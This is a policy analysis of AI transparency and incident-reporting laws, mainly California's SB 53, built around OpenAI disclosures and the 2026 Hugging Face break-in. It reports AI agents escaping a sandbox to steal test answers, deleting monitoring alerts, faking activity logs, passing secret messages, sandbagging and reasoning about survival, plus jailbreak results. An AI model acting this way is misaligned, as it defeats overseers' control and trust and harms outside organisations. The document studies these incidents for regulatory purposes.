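Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

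The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute was still unsettled in late July, when Johnston raised it again after the break-in at Hugging Face. The models involved, one of them an unreleased OpenAI system, had reportedly worked on their own for days. In a July article for Fortune, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston asking where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was clear.

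In that second article, Nolan calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, but in February he had reported the Midas Project's claim that SB 53 made it binding. The framework's legal status may have changed in between, because OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. If the safeguard clause now appears only in the voluntary document, the state would find it harder to enforce.

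The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both a framework that set a condition and a system card with a rating that seemed to meet it. Under SB 53, the apparent broken promise was also a possible violation of the law. In 2025 the same accusation would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation. But the allegation also depended on OpenAI's candour. If the company had rated the model just below High, outsiders could have compared the two documents and found no conflict, even if the rating was wrong.

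### Bad news that OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI included other unflattering results in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Britain's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around the model's safeguards. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests. In a separate campaign, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. Apollo Research reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". SB 53 requires only summaries, so OpenAI could probably have left out most of these details.

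Acting on some bad news also takes time and effort. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, it disclosed that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Fortune (2026) reported that the improvements had taken "substantial engineering work". The disclosure may have helped advertise Astra by telling customers how capable it was, but OpenAI would not have needed to pause work if it had only wanted attention.

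The GPT-5.3-Codex card also describes a flaw in one of OpenAI's tests. The model had to break into a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. It set off alarms, but then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed in a log. It used the key to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

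Officials can learn from this that a model may hide evidence of what it did when it has the chance, and that a mistake in a test can change the result. They can then ask other companies whether they check how a model passed a test as well as whether it passed.

OpenAI's disclosure of the exposed key is stronger evidence of candour than its disclosure of the jailbreak. Staff at the AI Security Institute already knew that they had broken OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI would have taken a risk by claiming that nobody had. The exposed key was inside OpenAI's test network, where outsiders were very unlikely to discover it.

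Even so, OpenAI probably lost little by describing a flaw it had already fixed, and the story also made the model look skilled. It had more to lose from the announcement about Astra, which came with a pause and expensive engineering.

These examples, all from one company, show that a developer will sometimes volunteer bad news. They don't show how much bad news developers withhold, because nobody outside a company knows how many bad results it has. Wan and colleagues and Zhu found more disclosure of capabilities than of risks, and of strengthened commitments than of weakened ones. These patterns could mean that companies chose to withhold bad news, but companies may also have tested for fewer risks, or their staff may have paid more attention to new commitments.

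To check how complete a report is, a researcher would need a full list of the tests the developer ran. Suppose the developer ran 40 tests, ten of which had worrying results, and published 20, only one of which did. If it had picked the 20 at random, about five would have had worrying results, and the chance of one or none would have been about 0.4%. The researcher could then be fairly sure that the developer hadn't picked them at random, though it might have had a good reason, such as keeping details about weapons secret.

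An auditor or regulator could obtain a list of a developer's tests from the company's records. The developer could also publish the list before it starts testing, so that readers would notice a missing result. Without a list, researchers can compare the developer's scores with those of independent evaluators who tested the same version. If the evaluators regularly found more worrying results, that would suggest the developer had reported selectively, although the evaluators might have tried harder to draw out the model's abilities.

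### Has the law made reports better?

Wan et al. and Mamirov et al. published their results in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so those results can't show what the law changed. The AI Safety Index covers the first five months of 2026. xAI's overall grade fell from D in the previous edition to F, and Meta's rose from D to D+. But those grades also reflect matters such as military contracts and whistleblower policies, and the institute added two indicators in the new edition.

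Of the four projects, only Zhu makes a direct before-and-after comparison, and it covers safety frameworks, not the transparency reports on individual models. The silent revision rate was 60% for three revisions completed before 1 January 2026 and 67% for five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that developers became more open about their changes once California required them to publish a justification.

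xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a more pointed question. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no account of the revision from xAI at all. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer and published no justification elsewhere within SB 53's 30 days, it may have missed a duty that is much easier to check than the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

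No study yet appears to have measured SB 53's effect on the quality of transparency reports. A researcher could start by scoring each large developer's last system card of 2025 and first of 2026 against the STREAM standard. Any improvement would be difficult to attribute to SB 53 alone, because the same companies were also preparing for the EU to start enforcing its rules in August, and more capable models had given them more to report.

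## What did the 2026 Hugging Face break-in show about incidents and unreleased models?

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. Cal OES later took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had stopped an autonomous AI agent that had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

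*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an early account by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports that OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them. OpenAI confined the models to a sandbox, a closed test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The agents found a way out, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

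The attack was bigger than the first accounts suggested. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, examine part of the incident, and they reported in late August. According to the local news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, whereas KQED had earlier described it as lasting hours.

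The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's public statement was voluntary. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public.

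In July, KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to mention it, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within two months, Google DeepMind and Meta had both disclosed some. On 18 September, Google announced that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude gained access to three outside organisations.

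### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the break-in met each part of that definition.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

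The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. If OpenAI had been testing whether its models would lie to their supervisors, any lies would be exempt. Arnold and Llerena considered this requirement arguably met, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, nobody had designed the test to make the models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

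Finally, the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found this the hardest part to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than the catastrophes SB 53 describes. Because an incident must meet every part, they concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

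Cal OES was less hesitant. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible for ordinary incidents such as a stolen laptop, because a report would teach the state nothing about AI. The Hugging Face attack was different because the developer's own models carried it out.

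Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to get involved. Wiener wrote both bills, so he is not a neutral judge. But SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, which might have given an independent auditor a reason to examine OpenAI's test environment before the agents escaped.

### What METR's findings change

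Snow testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their report, and Arnold and Llerena wrote a month before it. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger. A developer reads activity logs to find out what its agents have done. If the agents wrote false entries so that OpenAI's staff wouldn't notice the escape, they did almost exactly what the statute describes. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were only trying to earn a better score, but they would still have been misleading their developer.

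The findings are less relevant to the exclusion of tests. The secret message board was not part of a hacking exercise, which supports Arnold and Llerena's reading.

It is still doubtful whether the incident demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify their records are more worrying than one agent that gets out of a sandbox. If a developer can't trust its logs, it may be slow to stop an attack on a hospital or a power company. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A court could reasonably decide either way, though OpenAI's argument for not reporting is weaker than it looked in July.

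The sequence also shows a problem with the definition. OpenAI had the logs, so it was in the best position to judge whether its agents had deceived it, and Cal OES had no report it could use to check. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this kind of information, but the law requires a report only when somebody already has it.

Even a compulsory report might have revealed little, because Cal OES requests so few details on its form. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know, including how secure the sandbox was, what incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, and later acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

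A similar attack would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. Their shorter reporting deadlines would help only if the company first decided that the event had to be reported.

### Stronger models with no public report

OpenAI had not released the stronger model in the Hugging Face attack, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on it. An official could have read every system card on OpenAI's website without learning what that model could do.

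Under SB 53, an early warning was most likely to appear in the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. But it is unclear whether a model undergoing a hacking test counts as being in "internal use". Someone could argue that it does not, because testing is how a company decides whether to use a model. The summaries would then not have to cover tests like this one, in which a developer runs its strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

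Arnold and Llerena warn that the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If it does, officials will learn less and less about the most capable models in existence from published reports.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because nothing is known to have gone wrong outside the company. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by Reuters on 28 September, said the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

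OpenAI seems to have been right to shelve the model, and a rule that punished companies for shelving bad models would be foolish. But because the model wasn't released, SB 53 didn't require a transparency report. The law also doesn't count deception as a critical safety incident when it appears in a test designed to elicit it. The required public reports therefore cover only models that companies thought fit to release, and a developer may never have to publish the results that persuaded it to abandon a model.

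Officials have good reason to want those results. A developer often builds its next model with much the same methods, so a serious failure may recur, perhaps in a form that is harder to detect. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it had to send Cal OES a summary, but everyone else had to rely on Jain's explanation and newspaper reports.

Companies train many experimental models, and a full public report on every failure would be expensive and mostly useless. A short confidential notice would cost much less. For instance, a law could require a developer to tell officials when it cancels the release of a frontier model on safety grounds and which tests the model failed.

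### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which the company had not supported until Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

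OpenAI's definition is an improvement because it would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to prove deception or catastrophic risk, but it is narrow. According to the complaint, swarms of experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The definition would not cover that access, because OpenAI is not a third party. It also might not cover an agent that defaced a public website without reaching confidential information.

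Monitoring would also do little for governments unless developers had to report what they found. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in hacking or biology, or a failure of the company's security. Companies would also have to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if it harmed nobody. To limit the work of reporting, companies could send a simple notice first and details later, with fuller disclosures required only for the most severe incidents. This would produce more reports than Cal OES seems to want, but many would be brief.

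Critics were suspicious of OpenAI's motives, though not always of its proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI advertises how frighteningly good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

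Another objection is that the rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He argues that the cost of extra staff, monitoring and security could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often cannot. California could reduce the problem by applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but that would exempt smaller companies, whose agents could also break into somebody's servers.

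OpenAI made its request with only days left in California's legislative session, and The Next Web noted that the changes might not pass in time. OpenAI has also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November.

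### California's lawsuit

State officials sought information from OpenAI without waiting for a new reporting duty. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and, on the 30th, served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information.

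Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The front page of the complaint cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by endangering computer systems the public depends on.

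California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while telling the public that it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

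No court has tested these claims yet. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total may include trivial escapes, so the undisclosed incidents were not necessarily as serious as the Hugging Face attack. But the state learned of the higher figure through an investigation, after months with no known report of the July attack under SB 53's reporting duty.

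California Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies included its published safety framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled.

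The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is using laws written for ordinary businesses to try to control how a developer tests unreleased models, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

### The Commission's inquiries

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. At least one may have been affected, since Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking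 OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission has only made its requests, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies.

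The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over them. This defence fits OpenAI's unreleased model well, but it would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI already offered that model in Europe.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. It would be odd to require a company to manage the risks of development but exempt everything it does before release. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only once a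 model is on the market, and that the exemption would mean very little if regulators could investigate any test that went wrong.

If its argument succeeds, the Commission could demand evidence about a dangerous model while the developer is still testing it. But if the lawyers are right and an unreleased model attacks a European hospital during a test, the Commission would have no power under the AI Act to make the developer explain what happened.

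## Can governments check and use what they are told?

The companies and the European Commission are still arguing about what officials may ask for, but officials also face problems once they have a report. For example, a developer might tell Cal OES in a quarterly summary that a model its staff use internally can find serious flaws in the software that runs water plants. The warning helps only if somebody at Cal OES reads it, understands it, decides whether to believe it and passes it to people who can protect the plants.

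### Who reads the reports

Cal OES hosts its reporting portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit that otherwise helps public bodies defend their computers. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES has about 1,900 positions.

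The agenda describes the SB 53 money as funding the channels through which reports arrive, and doesn't mention analysing the reports. Under an earlier draft of the bill, the Department of Justice would have reviewed incident reports. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the department expected to need eight people, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. Legislators then gave the job to Cal OES, too late for the bill's cost estimates to include that agency's costs. The proposed budget still gave the Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million, so California planned to have four times as many people enforcing the law as receiving reports under it.

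Two people may be enough to read everything. If Brookings was right that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, those companies would send 20 to 32 quarterly summaries a year. Judging what they send is harder. A cybersecurity centre is well placed to assess a report about hacking, but its staff would probably need outside help with a claim about virology. All three state laws require officials to review the incident reports that developers send, but none expressly requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries.

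The committee's staff also wrote that Cal OES's updates on its replacement of the 9-1-1 emergency call system had left out or understated significant challenges. The project is years late and has cost $456.6 million since 2019. Legislators will depend on the same agency to tell them what AI developers have reported.

New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has experience handling confidential filings. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs. Illinois will charge developers fees in the same way. Neither office should therefore have to compete with disaster response for funding, but a handful of companies will be paying for their own supervisor and will have a financial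 interest in its size.

The AI Office is much bigger. In 2025 the European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists, but many of them work on things other than supervising the most capable models.

| Recipient | Can it demand more documents? | Can it test the model? | Can it order an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53 gives it no such power | No | No |
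| New York's office | Not directly, but it can write rules that require more reporting | No | No |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | It can ask for the redacted audit report | No | No, but developers must arrange an audit every year from 2028 |
| AI Office | Yes | Yes | It can have independent experts evaluate a model |

If Cal OES doubted the summary about water plants, it could ask the developer for the test results, but the developer could refuse because SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to see them. California Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas, but OpenAI's response to his included heavily redacted messages, which suggests that subpoenas are a slow way to settle a technical question. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with five developers.

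### Is anyone complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Bauer-Kahan also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Epoch AI's estimates contradict this, putting three models from earlier in 2025 above the computing threshold. But the remark about compliance is fair. Anyone can look up whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report, but people outside government can't easily find out whether it has sent its internal-use summaries. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute shows that SB 53 exempts those summaries from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES could announce how many companies had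 filed without revealing what they wrote, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

The hearing also showed how little information the state had. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he couldn't yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the Hugging Face attack because the company was still investigating. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified the same day that the attack had not met the reporting threshold. Cal OES could tell that nobody had died, but finding out whether the agents had deceived OpenAI required logs that OpenAI itself hadn't finished studying.

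Legislators have other ways to learn about AI. Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing, said they invite company representatives to give briefings and suggested that colleagues also request briefings from Cal OES. Jeff Gonzalez, another member, complained that the Legislature was "being informed post incident".

The state also relies on the developers for practical help. On the day of the hearing, the governor announced an AI cyberdefence programme at the Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also hosts the reporting portal. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that California's security staff had already used the company's models to find 40 vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had offered several states up to $1 million in free credits. Officials who use the models every day should become better at judging reports about them, but they may also become less willing to quarrel with the suppliers.

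### The first annual reports

Cal OES's first annual report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's list of agency reports. The report will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed. It won't identify companies, and it doesn't have to cover what their models can do. It may also leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, because Cal OES thinks OpenAI had no duty to report it.

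If the report lists zero incidents, legislators won't know whether nothing dangerous happened, companies failed to report what did, or several alarming things happened but none met the definition of an incident. If it lists two, readers may be able to guess which of the few companies were involved, so Cal OES will have a reason to keep the description vague.

New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Both states' reports must also include recommendations for changing the law, and may include anything else the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York's office could therefore describe, in general terms, how the abilities of unreleased models had changed over the year.

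### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Officials who can't test a model themselves have to rely on someone else's check. OpenAI offered one after the attack on Hugging Face. Lindsay told the hearing that "we're not here to mark our own homework" and named three outside organisations. The security company CrowdStrike was helping respond to the attack, and METR and Redwood Research were studying the agents' behaviour.

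METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal, including that the agents had faked some of their logs, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Mission Local, it restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so this restriction excluded at least 25 days between the first signs and 26 June. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

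An official would learn a lot from that investigation about what AI agents can do, but much less about whether OpenAI can safely run the next test, because that depends on what the company's managers knew and did. The investigators disclosed these limits, and they were reasonable to accept partial access when the alternative was none. But an organisation that wants to investigate the next incident still needs the developer to invite it back.

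Illinois's compulsory audits solve part of this problem. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must have an auditor, must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, and can't make the auditor's payment depend on the results. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the audit's method and any conflicts of interest.

But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it every year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois General Assembly's text also allows the developer to protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. Those rules would make it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test records with a published system card.

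The auditing standards are also unsettled. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", as Levi and colleagues note, but accountants developed those over decades for financial statements, and frontier AI safety has nothing as mature. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law doesn't define the "internal controls" an auditor must assess. The law also lets developers decide what to redact, so the state could learn that a company had departed from its framework without seeing enough detail to judge how serious the departure was.

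Illinois's auditor checks whether a company followed its own procedures, while the EU code's external evaluators test the model. The evaluators would be more useful for the water plants, because they might find the hacking ability themselves. However, the code excuses signatories from outside testing in some cases, whereas Illinois makes no such exceptions to its audits. The two checks would work better together, because an auditor could examine whether a company that did not use evaluators had really tried to find any, or had evidence that its model was as safe as an earlier one.

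Outside evaluators can also make mistakes. Guru told the hearing that an outside partner had run the tests in which Claude broke into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the partner had left the connection open. A government that requires outside testing will have to consider the testers' security as well as their independence.

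### What forty years of pollution reports suggest

American factories have reported on themselves for much longer than AI developers have. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

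*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases of the chemicals originally listed fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The law that created the inventory set no limits on pollution, so its supporters often cite the drop as proof that disclosure alone can change behaviour.

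Some of the reported fall probably did not happen. The law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious patterns in their first digits. Factories can also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

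Researchers could discover all this because every factory reports the same chemicals to the inventory in the same unit, on the same form, every year, and the results are public. The EPA also had monitors that didn't depend on the factories. Of these features, SB 53 has only public reports, and they have no common form.

California could fairly easily copy the Toxics Release Inventory's form and yearly reporting date, but not its unit of measurement. A pound of lead is the same in every factory, but "success on a hacking task" depends on the task, the tools and the number of attempts. The inventory covers some 20,000 sites, enough for unusual statistical patterns to stand out, while SB 53 covers a few companies whose products change every few months. Detailed results on biological weapons can also help someone trying to make them, whereas a neighbour who learns how much lead a factory releases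 can't use the number to release more.

### Six ways to get better information

Several proposals try to fill these gaps. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to their report have since joined the government or AI developers. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which are relevant to any recommendation that would affect one of the three employers. Chen's move also suggests that Cal OES is hiring people who know the subject.

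**Minimum tests.** Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because companies otherwise have a reason to test less. Guru suggested a test that would suit a state government, in which developers could try out a model on simulated copies of California's most critical networks before release. If every large developer had to give its model the same number of attempts on a simulated water plant, officials could compare the results. Building the simulations and keeping them realistic would require specialists and almost certainly cost more than $618,000 a year.

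Official tests go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the older version of ExploitBench, so a government that had required that test by law would now be collecting useless numbers. A company with a weak model could also pass an easy official test and advertise the result. A law could avoid some of these problems by setting only the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and how hard testers must try, and letting an expert body choose and replace the tasks.

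**A standard format** would take the least work of these proposals, because developers already have most of the facts that a template such as STREAM covers, and Illinois already requires summaries that software can read. But a standard format can make different tests look alike. Two companies might both report no successes in 20 attempts, even though one had expert testers work for weeks and the other used a simple prompt. The format would have to include these testing conditions, and officials would have to read them.

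**Regular reports on internal models.** The three states already ask for quarterly summaries, but only of assessments that companies choose to make. Arnold and Llerena would shift the focus of reporting from launches to models the public can't use. A developer might have to assess its most capable internal model every three months, whether or not it planned a release. This would add little work for a company that already tests its models constantly.

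Security is the most serious objection. A file describing what every unreleased American model can do would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and state and local computers are not hard to break into. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a cyberattack had forced a California city to shut down its technology that weekend, including its 911 system. Officials could reduce the danger by keeping only short summaries and reading the rest at the company's offices, as auditors in Illinois may have to.

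**More kinds of incident.** Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence for reporting near misses. Guru said that the disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, and within weeks it had found the three break-ins. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53's reporting duty couldn't have covered its part in any case.

A wider definition of an incident could overwhelm a small agency, though. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If eight companies each reported 80 such events a year, Cal OES would receive 640 reports. Spending half a day on each would take 320 working days, about 70% of two people's working year. Most reports would be trivial, and the staff would have to find the few that weren't. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for very little information about most incidents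 and more about the worst.

New York's office can already write rules that add reporting requirements. Arnold and Llerena argue that other regulators need a narrow version of this power, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and not worth reporting by 2028. They would also let officials investigate after a serious incident, when the officials know which questions to ask. Both powers would require lawyers and technical staff that Cal OES doesn't appear to have.

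Opponents can fairly object that an agency with rulemaking power could bring back, without a vote, broader duties that California's legislators considered and removed. Companies could also face three sets of rules that change at different times. Legislators could limit the agency's power to setting the contents of forms and the list of reportable incidents, and decide themselves which companies to cover.

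**Sharing between agencies.** Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has already paid most of the cost of a report by the time an agency receives it. If the report then stays with officials who can't act on it, the public gets almost nothing in return. Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which may be the most likely source of information about national security threats. States often lack the expertise to deal with these threats, and the federal government usually takes the lead.

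European regulators could also share the reports they receive with other governments. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from a Model Report without requiring the developer to write another. But each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A developer that expects its report to circulate among a dozen agencies may write it more cautiously, and the first agency would then learn less than it does now.

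### The case for keeping the duties narrow

Defenders of SB 53 as it stands can argue that broad reporting duties use up officials' attention, which is a stronger argument than that regulation slows companies down. A report is useful only if someone pays attention to it. American banks and other financial institutions, which face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions but rarely for reporting too many, filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Investigators can't read most of them closely. Similarly, a small office that receives three serious incident reports a year will study each one closely, but if it receives hundreds, it may miss an important one, such as a report about a water plant.

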